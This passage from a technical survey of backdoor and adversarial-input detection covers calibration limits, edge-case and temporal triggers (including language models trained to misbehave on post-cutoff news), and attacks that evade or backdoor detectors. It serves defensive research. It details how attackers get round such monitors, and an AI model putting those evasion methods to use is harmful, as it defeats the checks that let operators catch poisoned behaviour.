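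Recalibration on unchecked inputs carries a similar risk. Suppose the defender recalibrates on the latest 1,000 inputs with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. If an attacker gets ten triggered inputs with the same high score into that set, the next triggered input with that score has a p-value of at least $11/1001$, or about 1.1%, so the detector accepts it.

### What a guarantee about clean inputs leaves out

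Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, applied conformal calibration to triggered inputs. Their defender has a poisoned model, its representations, and by default 1,000 clean samples. For each new input, the detector tests two hypotheses:

- $H_0$: the quantity that the detector measures has the same distribution as it does for clean inputs.
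- $H_1$: it has some other distribution.

Xian and colleagues point out that $H_1$ can't be "the input comes from the backdoor distribution", because the defender doesn't know that distribution. $H_1$ is instead "the input doesn't come from the clean distribution", which may also be true of a benign image taken in fog. Rejecting $H_0$ for that image would be statistically correct, but calling it a backdoor input would be wrong.

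Their guarantee is about the particular clean sample that the defender has. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that sample gives a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$, provided that

$$\alpha > \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the right-hand side is 4.3%, so the theorem doesn't cover a target of 1%, which would take about 18,400 samples. For targets below 4.3%, the method sets the threshold at the highest clean score, which is safer than the formula alone would indicate. The chance that more than 1% of benign inputs score above the highest of 1,000 clean scores is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. But to be 95% sure of the 0.0095% rate in the earlier example, the defender would need the highest of about 31,500 clean scores, all from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

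The score itself measures how far an input's representation $z$ is from the clean mean $\mu$:

$$s(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top} M^{-1} (z-\mu),$$

where $M$ is a stabilised estimate of the clean covariance, so that distance counts for less in directions where clean inputs vary a lot. Across ten attacks, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.0 on CIFAR10 and between 0.71 and 0.99 on GTSRB. Qi and colleagues' two attacks, which were designed to hide poisoned training images, scored between 0.87 and 0.99. The measured false positive rates stayed within the theoretical limit, as they should with calibration and test images from the same distribution.

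A theoretical result in the same work helps to explain why fog is a problem for this score. Assume that clean data are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, that the classifier is linear, and that the trigger adds a fixed vector $\gamma$ to an input. The best possible score then depends on

$$2\gamma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z - \gamma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\gamma,$$

which measures movement in the direction of the trigger. Take two features with unit variance and no correlation, and let $\gamma = (0, 4)$. A triggered input at $(0,4)$ and a foggy one at $(4,0)$ are equally far from the mean, so the distance score can't separate them. The formula gives $+16$ for the first and $-16$ for the second. In this simplified setting the defender can work out $\gamma$ from the classifier. Nobody has such a formula for a deep network, so the practical method uses distance and treats all directions alike.

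### Calibrating on suspected poison

Conformal calibration can limit missed attacks instead of false alarms. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to screen the image–caption pairs that train models such as CLIP. A poisoned pair might combine a picture of a deer that contains a trigger with a caption about a cat. The paper's method, CASCADE, first treats the pairs whose captions fit their images worst as a reference set of poison. It then compares the remaining doubtful captions with those in the reference set, because poisoned captions about the same target tend to resemble one another.

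The null hypothesis is now that the pair is poisoned, so the calibrated threshold limits the share of poisoned pairs that CASCADE passes as benign, but not the number of benign pairs it discards. A change in the attack can invalidate this limit. A natural change in the benign pairs can't, though it could cause many more false alarms. The choice of reference set may be another weakness, since the most obvious poisoned pairs may not be typical of the subtle ones.

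In tests with a poison rate of 0.5%, CASCADE could catch every poisoned pair at an average false positive rate of 5.79%. Losing about 6% of a large training set may be acceptable. But if 10 of every 100,000 inputs to a deployed model contained a trigger, fewer than 0.2% of alarms would be real at the same false positive rate.

### Tests on shifted benign inputs

Direct tests of backdoor detectors on naturally shifted benign inputs are scarce, even in 2025 and 2026. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few. Many language-model services save time with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. If the main model has a backdoor and the draft model doesn't, a trigger should make them disagree. SpecGuard raises an alarm if the share of accepted proposals is abnormal.

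Wen and colleagues measured this share on four kinds of clean prompt. It averaged about 0.68 for summaries and 0.83 for mathematics problems, so a threshold that suits mathematics could flag many harmless requests for summaries. The share was still useful for detection, with an AUROC of 0.979 for chat, 1.000 for mathematics, 0.965 for code and 0.874 for summaries. Wen and colleagues recommend recalibrating on recent, representative traffic.

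Their main test used prompts from a single source. Catching 95% of triggered inputs meant a false positive rate between 3.3% and 9.7%, depending on the attack. If 10 in every 100,000 inputs were triggered, about one alarm in 350 would be real at the lower rate and about one in 1,000 at the higher rate.

*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for agents that operate graphical interfaces, with alarm rates of 0.5% to 0.9% under six benign shifts, though it presents this as an observation and not a guarantee. Detectors that judge whole models can have a similar problem. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the backdoor threshold. All of the original false positives came from models trained with one recipe.

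### Southwest aeroplanes as trucks

A natural input can also be the trigger, as with the jeans backdoor. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied edge-case backdoors, which respond to rare, unaltered inputs. They collected photographs of Southwest Airlines aeroplanes, labelled them "truck", and used them to poison a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Formally, a set of labelled examples is a $p$-edge-case set if

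$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every example } (x,y) \text{ in the set},$$

where $P_X$ is the distribution of natural inputs and $p$ is small but greater than zero. Wang and colleagues exclude $p = 0$ because inputs that could never occur naturally are easier to detect than rare ones. An input can be possible and still be missing from a particular dataset. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest aeroplanes, but such aeroplanes exist and CIFAR-10 has a class for them.

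Another backdoor used handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled as ones. A statistical model, fitted to a digit classifier's representations of ordinary digits to check that the Swedish sevens were rare, gave them much lower probability than ordinary digits. An input detector could use the same measure to flag them, but it would flag every seven in that style, including those sent to a model without a backdoor.

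The attacks took place in federated learning, with the attacker among the participants who send updates to the server. Wang and colleagues tested three image tasks, one task on the sentiment of tweets and one on predicting the next word. They report that an attacker who controlled 0.5% to 1% of participants could plant the backdoors. The attacker had to mix edge cases with ordinary data, because the attack was weak when the data had too few edge cases or nothing but edge cases.

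An attacker who could send any model to the server got past all the defences tested by keeping that model close enough to the shared one. An attacker who could only change the local data had less success. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum, two filters that favour updates similar to the rest, generally stopped that attack. The attacks weakened when honest participants held some of the same images with correct labels, but remained fairly strong when those participants held half.

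The filters that worked also rejected updates from honest participants. In one experiment, the researchers gave Southwest images to the attacker and ten honest participants. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the honest participants took part in the same round. In another experiment, one honest participant had 588 correctly labelled photographs of aeroplanes from WOW, a different airline. Krum rejected that participant's updates too, and the shared model was poor at recognising WOW aeroplanes.

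This problem persists. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nearest comparably effective defence wrongly flagged 31% to 32% of honest participants when their data differed. The paper's own method kept the figure below 10%, but the three attacks used to test it did not include edge-case backdoors.

Those filters act on model updates during training, but a detector that screens inputs has the same difficulty. Suppose a service receives 500 kinds of unusual image, each making up one input in 10,000, so that together they are 5% of the traffic. If one kind is a trigger and the defender doesn't know which, a detector that flags all unusual images will be right in only 0.2% of its alarms. More calibration data would help the defender estimate how rare each kind is, but wouldn't reveal which one the attacker chose.

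### News from after the training cutoff

A trigger can also be common if it becomes common only after testing. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave differently when they received news headlines from after their training cutoff, the date their training data ended. Any model that stays in use long enough will receive such headlines from ordinary users, but someone who tests it soon after the cutoff has few or none to try.

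For this to work, the model has to represent the difference between past and future events. Price and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations that distinguished the two with 90% accuracy. Further training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour removed the temporal backdoors more effectively than it removed simpler ones, although the difference was smaller for the larger model. The models were modest in size, so the result offers only limited reassurance about the largest current ones.

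With a temporal trigger, the share of triggered inputs may be close to zero during testing and then grow for as long as the model is in use. A detector calibrated on older text could flag recent news whether or not the model has a backdoor. If the operator recalibrates on recent traffic to stop those alarms, many of the new calibration samples may be triggered inputs.

The date can be a trigger, and users may not know that it is in the prompt. *Dating the Model* (2026) describes how providers commonly add the current date above the user's instructions. The date may be the only part of the prompt that changes from one day to the next. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) documents that changes to the date also affect the outputs of ordinary models, so a different answer on a different date isn't enough to show that a model is poisoned.

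Wen and colleagues tested detectors on a backdoor of this general type, which responds to context such as a date or a deployment condition. ONION, a filter that looks for out-of-place words, had an AUROC of 0.502, essentially chance. SpecGuard, which monitors the model's response, scored 0.929. A simple measure of the prompt's improbability scored 0.803, so the trigger was still partly detectable from the text. It might be harder to detect in a service where every prompt contains a date.

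### Content, response and history

A detector cannot distinguish a natural trigger from benign shift by the content of the input alone. Suppose a clean language model and a copy with a temporal backdoor receive the same genuine headline, and the headline triggers the backdoor. Any score that depends only on the headline is identical for both models, so the detector either raises a false alarm on the clean model or misses the trigger on the backdoored one. The same problem arises with the hats discussed earlier and with the photograph of the Southwest aeroplane.

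The model's response can sometimes reveal a backdoor even when the input looks ordinary. SpecGuard can work on an ordinary-looking headline, as long as a trusted model would have continued differently. But when Wen and colleagues tested a backdoor that promoted a brand in fluent, relevant answers, the AUROC was only 0.572, because the responses were close to what a clean model might write.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) look at how the model arrives at its output. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the model's error changes on a new input and on a set of trusted samples. For a clean input, the error tends to rise and fall with the error on some of the trusted samples. For a triggered input, the correlation is weaker, which suggests that the model is relying on something other than what it uses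 for the trusted samples.

The score is ambiguous, since adversarial examples and images from outside the training distribution can also have weak correlations. But in a poisoned CIFAR-10 model, triggered, adversarial and out-of-distribution images formed separate clusters based on the correlations among the inputs. This is preliminary evidence that a defender can use the model's internal processing to distinguish a trigger from natural shift, at least when the defender has a group of inputs to compare.

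It may not always do so. An unpoisoned classifier that was not trained on Southwest aeroplanes might label one a truck by mistake. If its internal processing also resembled that of the poisoned model, the two would differ only in that someone had deliberately trained one of them to give the wrong label. An operator who wants to catch wrong answers may not care about that difference when checking a single photograph. Part of the remedy could also be the same, since training on correctly labelled Southwest aeroplanes weakened the backdoor in Wang and colleagues' experiments. With a planted error, though, the operator also has to find out who supplied the labels and what else they changed.

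## What detectors built for one kind of input assume about the others

An input detector measures some property that malicious inputs tend to have. The model's predicted labels for these inputs may change too easily when someone perturbs the image or the model, or may be unusually hard to change. The inputs may lie far from the training data, or the network may process them in an unusual way. Each property is more typical of some malicious inputs than others, and an attacker who knows which one a detector relies on can try to make inputs that lack it.

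### Labels that change too easily or hardly at all

An adversarial example often lies just past the decision boundary, so moving the boundary slightly can restore the original label. A fixed trigger usually pushes inputs well past the boundary, and their labels can stay the same under disturbances that change the labels of clean inputs.

If disturbing the two-feature poisoned model from earlier adds random noise to the model's score for an input, an input labelled "positive" changes label when the noise pushes that score below zero.

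| Input | Score | Chance of a new label, noise of 0.3 | Chance of a new label, noise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | $+0.1$ | 37% | 48% |
| Clean positive | $+1$ | 0.04% | 31% |
| Negative with a trigger of $x_2 = 0.8$ | $+2.2$ | almost none | 14% |

The noise figures are standard deviations. A little noise changes the adversarial example's label but not those of the clean and triggered inputs. With a lot of noise, clean inputs change label more often than triggered ones, so the detector has to flag inputs whose labels stay the same to catch the triggered ones. Either attacker can defeat the test by aiming for a score of $+1$, the same as a clean positive. This takes a larger perturbation for the adversarial example and a weaker trigger ($x_2 = 0.5$) for the triggered input.

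Jin and colleagues built a two-stage detector on this reversal. They made 100 copies of a network, added random noise to the weights of each copy's fully connected layers, and counted how many copies changed an input's label. To detect adversarial examples, they used noise with a variance of 0.2 to 0.35 times the largest weight, depending on the dataset. To detect triggers, they raised this factor to 0.65 and reversed the decision rule.

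A statistical test turns the counts into a decision. If $z$ of $n$ copies change the label, the test computes

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z},$$

where $p_0$ is a rate of label changes slightly above a chosen threshold and $p_1$ is a rate slightly below it. With $p_0 = 0.6$ and $p_1 = 0.4$, one change in ten copies gives a ratio of about 26, which is strong evidence for a stable label. At low noise, that suggests a benign input. At high noise, it suggests a trigger.

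Detectors that rely only on the fragility of adversarial perturbations did badly on triggers. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours or smooths the image, then checks whether the classifier's confidence changes. Region-based classification classifies many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. Both can undo a small adversarial perturbation, but a trigger such as a white square remains after both, and the poisoned model still gives the attacker's label.

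### Four adapted detectors

Jin and colleagues compared the mutation test with three other methods first proposed for adversarial examples. In one of them, which they call activation space, a simple classifier at each layer of the network predicts the label from the activations. The predictions for a clean input usually settle on the correct label. For an adversarial example or a triggered input, they tend to start with the true class and switch to the wrong one in deeper layers. If clean inputs switch at layer $i$ with probability $p_i$, a switch there adds $\log p_i$ to the input's score, and no switch adds $\log(1-p_i)$. With $p_i = 2\%$, a switch lowers the score by about 3.9 and no switch lowers it by only 0.02, so one switch at a layer where clean inputs rarely switch can be enough to flag the input.

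The other two methods look for inputs that lie far from clean data. Kernel density estimation takes the clean samples $X_t$ with the same predicted label $t$ and computes

$$\text{KDE}(x,t) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the representation in the last hidden layer and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a neighbour's contribution fades with distance. A low density is suspicious. Local intrinsic dimensionality compares the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest clean samples:

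$$\text{LID}(x,t) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

The value is low when an input has a few close neighbours and others farther away, and high when all its neighbours are about equally distant, as they tend to be for an input away from the clean data.

The tests used four backdoors, each of which succeeded at least 97% of the time. The triggers were small white squares on handwritten digits and traffic signs, and either a coloured square or a watermark across the whole picture on photographs of 83 celebrities. Jin and colleagues made the adversarial examples with a strong attack that searches for the smallest effective perturbation. The defender had 1,000 benign samples and full access to the network. Each cell gives the AUROC for adversarial examples, then for triggered inputs.

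| | Model mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.925 / 0.967 |
| Traffic signs | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.907 / 0.993 |
| Faces, coloured square | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.877 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.849 / 0.808 | 0.945 / 0.957 | 0.780 / 0.709 | 0.851 / 0.759 |

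Triggers were easier to detect than adversarial examples in ten of the 16 comparisons, with one tie. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the larger distance between triggered and clean inputs. With the mutation test, however, adversarial examples were mostly easier to detect, because some triggered inputs lay close enough to the decision boundary to change label along with the clean ones. The watermark was also hard to detect with both methods that measure distance.

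They then tried universal perturbations, triggers that vary with the input, and a backdoor whose trigger is hidden in the training images. Local dimensionality had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, while mutation's AUROC dropped to 0.66 for input-specific triggers on faces. The hidden-trigger result on faces is hard to interpret because the classifier was only 35.6% accurate on clean images, so a user would probably have rejected it. Mutation is also slow, taking 230 milliseconds to check a digit that took 1.5 milliseconds to classify.

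A detector can score similarly on the two attacks without being able to tell them apart. Adversarial and triggered inputs behaved almost identically in activation space, so this method can flag both but can't identify which attack took place.

None of these attackers knew about the detectors, and Jin and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who controls training can penalise differences between triggered and clean inputs at every layer, as Tan and Shokri's discriminator did for one representation. An attacker who can only alter the input cannot change the network, but can search for a perturbation that also keeps the layers' predictions consistent. Benign images taken in fog might also make the predictions switch between layers, but the experiments didn't cover such shifts.

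### Four tests of stability

Several trigger-specific detectors rely on unusually stable or unusually uneven predictions. STRIP, the image-blending test, flags an input if its predictions have low entropy after blending, meaning that the network still gives nearly all its probability to one label. This suits a trigger that dominates the prediction, but it fails if the attacker trains the network to vary its predictions on blended triggered images, as Pang and colleagues did, or uses a weaker trigger, as Qi and colleagues did. An ordinary adversarial perturbation probably wouldn't survive the blending, so there is no particular reason to expect STRIP to flag it.

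SCALE-UP multiplies all the pixel values by several factors and flags the input if the label stays the same. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that pixels can't exceed 255. Multiplying a grey pixel of 100 by three turns it white, so a white trigger square on a grey background can disappear and lose its effect. A benign image with only black and white pixels doesn't change, so its label stays the same and SCALE-UP raises a false alarm.

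TeCo applies corruptions such as noise, blur, brightness changes and compression to each input image. A clean image tends to tolerate them to a similar degree. A trigger may survive a change in brightness but not a slight blur, and TeCo flags this unevenness. An attacker could presumably evade TeCo with a trigger that degrades at the same rate under every corruption, or as slowly as the rest of the image.

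Hou and colleagues' own method scales the model instead of the image, since weights have no upper limit. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise their inputs and then compute

$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

from the input $a$, with learned constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Multiplying both constants by 1.5 multiplies the layer's output by 1.5. IBD-PSC does this to more and more layers, starting near the end of the network, and averages the scaled models' confidence in the original label. With three poisoned models, the confidence for triggered images hardly changed, while it fell steadily for benign ones. In an unpoisoned model, it fell at almost the same rate for both.

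Hou and colleagues prove that, if a layer's outputs follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, a poisoned model gives the attacker's label to any input whose features are large enough. This would explain why scaling eventually moves benign inputs to that label but doesn't change the label of triggered inputs, which already have it. By the same argument, clean inputs from the attacker's class should also keep their label, which could cause false alarms.

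In 2025, *TED++* counted IBD-PSC among the most effective input detectors, but *RPP* (2026) found that IBD-PSC, SCALE-UP and STRIP all detected far fewer poisoned samples when the classes of the training set were heavily imbalanced. Averaged over ten settings with balanced data, IBD-PSC detected about 91% of poisoned samples, SCALE-UP 79% and STRIP 57%. With an imbalance ratio of 200, these rates fell to 43%, 25% and 10%, and IBD-PSC's false positive rate rose from about 10% to 24%.

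A detector's performance also depends on the type of data. On an audio model, *STEP* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.9997 and 1.000 for STRIP against two triggers added to the recording, but almost exactly 0.5 for SCALE-UP against all seven attacks. SCALE-UP relies on scaling the input, which can strengthen a trigger in an image model that applies one fixed normalisation to the whole dataset, but making a recording louder has no effect if the model adjusts the volume of each recording separately. NEO also performed at chance level. It masks a tenth of a second at a time, which can't remove a trigger that alters the entire recording.

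*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found STRIP and TeCo ineffective against backdoors in segmentation models, which assign a label to every pixel. Kou and colleagues adapted STRIP and SCALE-UP to agents that operate graphical interfaces, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. STRIP caught 93.7% of the steps that contained a patch trigger, but at most 16.9% of those with any other kind of trigger. SCALE-UP flagged no steps. Its score takes only a few values, and the highest was so common among clean steps that any threshold low enough to flag steps would have exceeded the target false positive rate.

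### Ten detectors in 2017

Earlier work on detecting adversarial examples had already shown that tests can be misleading if they don't include an attacker who adapts to the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against a strong attack that ignored the detector. When Carlini and Wagner tailored an attack to each detector, five added no protection, three added only a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The ten included the kernel density test that Jin and colleagues later adapted.

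The basic attack looks for an image $x'$ near the original $x$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's score for label $i$, $t$ is the attacker's label and $c$ balances the two terms. With $\kappa = 0$, the search has no reason to go beyond the boundary. With $\kappa = 10$, it aims for a lead of ten points over every other label. Fragility is therefore a choice that the attacker can change by adjusting one number.

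Carlini and Wagner evaded a separate detector network by treating "malicious" as one more label. They defined a combined score that ranks this label first whenever the detector would flag the image, then ran the ordinary attack on that score. An image that reaches the attacker's label therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. One detector had caught 98% of ordinary adversarial digits, but the combined attack evaded it every time with perturbations only about 10% larger. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the same kind of detector was weak even against the ordinary attack, with a false positive rate of 40% when it caught 70% of adversarial examples.

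An attacker who knows the type of detector but not its weights may still be able to evade it by training a similar detector on other data and finding inputs that fool the copy. This relies on the same inputs also fooling the real detector.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason for this record. Call a detector robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives that same label or rejects the image. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

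1. Give the detector an altered image $\hat{x}$ that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's label.
2. Otherwise, search for any image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and return the label of $x'$.

The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. Any $x'$ the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$. Since the detector accepted $x'$, the label of $x'$ must be correct.

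The search could take impossibly long for a neural network, so the construction isn't a practical way to build a classifier, but it is useful for checking claims. Suppose a detector on CIFAR-10 is robust for 90% of images against pixel changes of up to 8/255. The construction would turn it into a classifier that is robust for 90% of images against changes of up to 4/255, while the best known classifier reached about 79% without extra data. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classification is limited more by data than by computing power. He therefore argues that a claim to have built such a detector deserves as much scepticism as a claim to have built such a classifier.

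The results reported for 12 of the 14 published detectors he reviewed implied classifiers far more robust than any known. This doesn't prove the results were wrong, but later attacks completely broke many of the detectors. The reduction also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector robust at $\epsilon$, but the detector rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. Adaptive tests have since become common in work on defences, including work published in 2026, though the people who propose a defence often also design the attacks used to test it.

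Tramèr's theorem holds for any measure of distance, but it applies to detectors that must handle every image within that distance. A detector that only has to recognise one planted trigger has a much easier task. It could flag every image containing a yellow square without making the classifier robust to anything else.

The theorem is consistent with this because its reduction can hold trivially. If the distance places each clean image exactly $\epsilon$ from its version with the yellow square, and every other pair of images farther apart, then no image lies within $\epsilon/2$ of another. The classifier from the construction is then robust only on unaltered images.

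The barrier applies again if a detector is supposed to catch every harmful change to as many as 24 pixels, planted or not, because such a detector would imply a classifier that withstands any change to 12. The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so it also covers poisoned models. A distance large enough to cover a large trigger, such as a watermark over the whole image, may also reach genuine images of other classes. The detector has to accept those images with their own labels, so in that case no detector could meet the definition. The reduction is therefore a reason to doubt claims that a detector catches all small triggers, but not a reason to doubt detectors designed for a particular kind.

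### Standard OOD scores on attacked inputs

Scores developed for natural shift assume that a bad input lies far from the training data. *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (Fu, Krishnamurthy et al., 2022) tests some of them on both natural OOD images and triggers. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez et al., 2024) tests 16 of them on adversarial examples. The table gives the AUROC for two scores used in both papers, low confidence and Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation is from clean ones, allowing for their natural spread.

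| Inputs | Low confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Natural OOD images, CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.915 | 0.905 |
| Triggered inputs, average over ten triggers | 0.549 | 0.759 |
| DeepFool adversarial examples, CIFAR-10 | 0.869 | 0.796 |
| PGD adversarial examples, CIFAR-10 | 0.436 | 0.845 |
| DeepFool adversarial examples, ImageNet | 0.608 | 0.492 |
| PGD adversarial examples, ImageNet | 0.041 | 1.000 |

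The rows use different networks, so only large gaps between them mean much. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, which often leaves the classifier with low confidence. PGD takes repeated steps that increase the classifier's error and doesn't stop when the label changes, so it can produce a wrong answer with very high confidence. On ImageNet, a PGD image looked more ordinary than a clean one by the confidence score about 96% of the time.

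Twelve of the 16 scores had an AUROC of about 0.05 or less on those images. Only two versions of Mahalanobis distance did well, and both were much weaker against DeepFool. None of the attacks in this test was designed to fool the detectors. In an earlier study, *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) took images that belonged to none of the classes and perturbed them towards a chosen label. The detectors caught close to 85% of the unperturbed images but missed up to 99.8% of the perturbed ones.

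Triggers don't affect these scores consistently either. With an invisible trigger on ImageNet photographs, Fu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.936 for low confidence and 0.048 for Mahalanobis distance, so the model was less confident on triggered inputs than on clean ones, but the triggered inputs were closer to the clean mean. With one trigger on CIFAR-10 the pattern was reversed, with an AUROC of 0.299 for low confidence and 0.975 for Mahalanobis distance. A defender could turn a very low AUROC into a good one by flipping the score, but usually wouldn't know which way the trigger shifts it.

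Fu and colleagues did much better with a score based on the overlap of two distributions with densities $f_P$ and $f_Q$,

$$\eta(P,Q) = \int \min\big[f_P(x), f_Q(x)\big]\,dx,$$

which is 1 minus their total variation distance. In the earlier fog example, the old and new score distributions had an overlap of about 0.73. The detector computes an upper limit on the overlap between a new input and some clean samples. The limit falls as the input moves away from the clean mean, and as its distance from the origin becomes less typical. With only ten clean samples per class, the average AUROC was 0.967 for triggers and 0.961 for natural OOD images on CIFAR-10.

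That result shows that many triggered inputs lie away from clean ones in a poisoned model's representations, even if the usual scores miss them. It also means that either an attack or natural shift can raise the same alarm. No attacker in the study tried to make triggered inputs match clean ones on this score, but an attacker who controls training could add a term for it to the objective, as DRUPE does with its distance terms.

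### A backdoor in the outlier score

An attacker with access to training can make the out-of-distribution (OOD) score itself respond to a trigger. BATOD, the attack in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024), uses two kinds of trigger. An in-trigger makes the detector treat an image from outside every class as in-distribution, and an out-trigger makes it treat an in-distribution image as OOD.

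The attacker can see and alter 10% of the training set and uses that portion to train a substitute network. To plant the in-triggers, the attacker distorts training images until they no longer look like their class, adds a faint pattern computed for that class, and labels them as that class anyway. The victim network learns to be confident about strange images that carry the pattern.

Out-triggers need a different approach, because training a network on a pattern with a consistent label makes it more confident when the pattern appears. So the attacker adds a copy of each patterned image to the training data for every label in the dataset. With ten classes, the same picture appears once labeled as a cat, once as a truck and so on, which trains the network to be less confident about images with the pattern. After deployment, a patterned image should still get the correct label, but with low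 confidence.

On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, using low confidence to detect foreign objects gave an AUROC of 0.841 when no trigger was present. Adding BATOD's triggers to images of both foreign and familiar objects reduced the AUROC to 0.023, meaning that the foreign objects almost always received higher confidence than the familiar ones. Nine ordinary backdoor attacks left the AUROC between 0.44 and 0.60, because they aim to confuse known classes with one another. Seven defences designed to remove or suppress backdoors raised the AUROC under BATOD to at most 0.158.

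Changing the score didn't help much. With the same poisoned network, the AUROC was 0.073 for ODIN (a refinement of the confidence score), 0.025 for distance to the nearest clean samples, and 0.051 for a Gaussian mixture model. All three rely on the poisoned network's outputs or representations. The effect of the in-triggers alone is less clear, because Taghavi and Mirzaei report an AUROC of 0.198 in one comparison and 0.025 in another.

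An attacker without access to training can perturb an out-of-distribution (OOD) image to fool an OOD score, as Sehwag and colleagues did, but has to work with whatever the network has learned. BATOD's attacker trains the network in advance to respond to a trigger. An attacker could also put out-triggers on harmless images until the operator, tired of false alarms, loosens the detector's threshold.

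### Hardening a model against one attack

Instead of detecting adversarial examples, a defender can use adversarial training so that small perturbations no longer change the label. But in their experiments for *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found that networks that were harder to fool with adversarial examples were more vulnerable to backdoors.

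NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), which summarizes the paper's peer reviews, suggests a narrower reading, in which adversarially trained networks may learn a trigger more readily if the attacker puts it on training images that already belong to the target class, because these networks tend to rely on different features. Such a trigger is consistent with the labels, so the labels don't discourage the network from learning it.

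Later results support the narrower reading. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports a case in which the attack succeeded every time after ordinary training, across various poison rates, but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. Error on clean test images rose from 1–2% to 3–6%. With 5% of the data poisoned, the adversarially trained network got 7% of its training samples wrong, compared with 1% after ordinary training, which suggests that it had not learned most of the poisoned samples.

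*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) tested a wider range of settings and found that the effect of adversarial training on backdoor attacks depends heavily on the kind and size of perturbation used. The common kinds helped only against certain triggers. Training on spatially altered images gave notable protection against patches, and a hybrid of several kinds protected against more types of trigger. A defender who knows only that a model has had adversarial training therefore can't tell whether that training made a backdoor attack easier or harder.

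Adversarial training also has a mixed effect on natural backdoors, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* examined five ImageNet networks trained against perturbations of different sizes. With small training perturbations, one search method consistently found natural backdoors that worked more than 70% of the time. Larger training perturbations didn't steadily reduce the problem, since a second search found a pattern that worked 20% of the time at size 1 and one that worked 60% of the time at size 3. At size 5, the pattern from the first search was too large to count as a backdoor, but that network had also lost a good deal of accuracy.

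## What can be proved about detecting triggered inputs

Experiments can show which attacks a detector catches, but not whether some better detector would catch them all. A theorem can settle that question for a precisely defined game between an attacker and a defender. The published theorems cover games with different rules, which explains most of the apparent conflict between their results. Detection is impossible under one set of rules and possible under another, and under a third, users can't tell a poisoned model from a clean one.

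### Detectors with more and more information

Pichler and colleagues begin with a game about training data. A coin flip decides whether $N$ training samples all come from the clean distribution $P_0$ or from the training mixture, which adds samples from the attacker's distribution $P_b$ at poison rate $\gamma$. The detector must guess the result, so an error of 50% is no better than chance.

The attacker may choose any $P_b$ whose total variation distance from $P_0$ is at least $1-\beta$. This rule favours the detector because it limits how much the two distributions can overlap, to at most 0.1% when $\beta = 0.001$. However, the detector must work for every pair that satisfies the rule.

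| Type of detector | What it has |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and $M$ extra clean samples |
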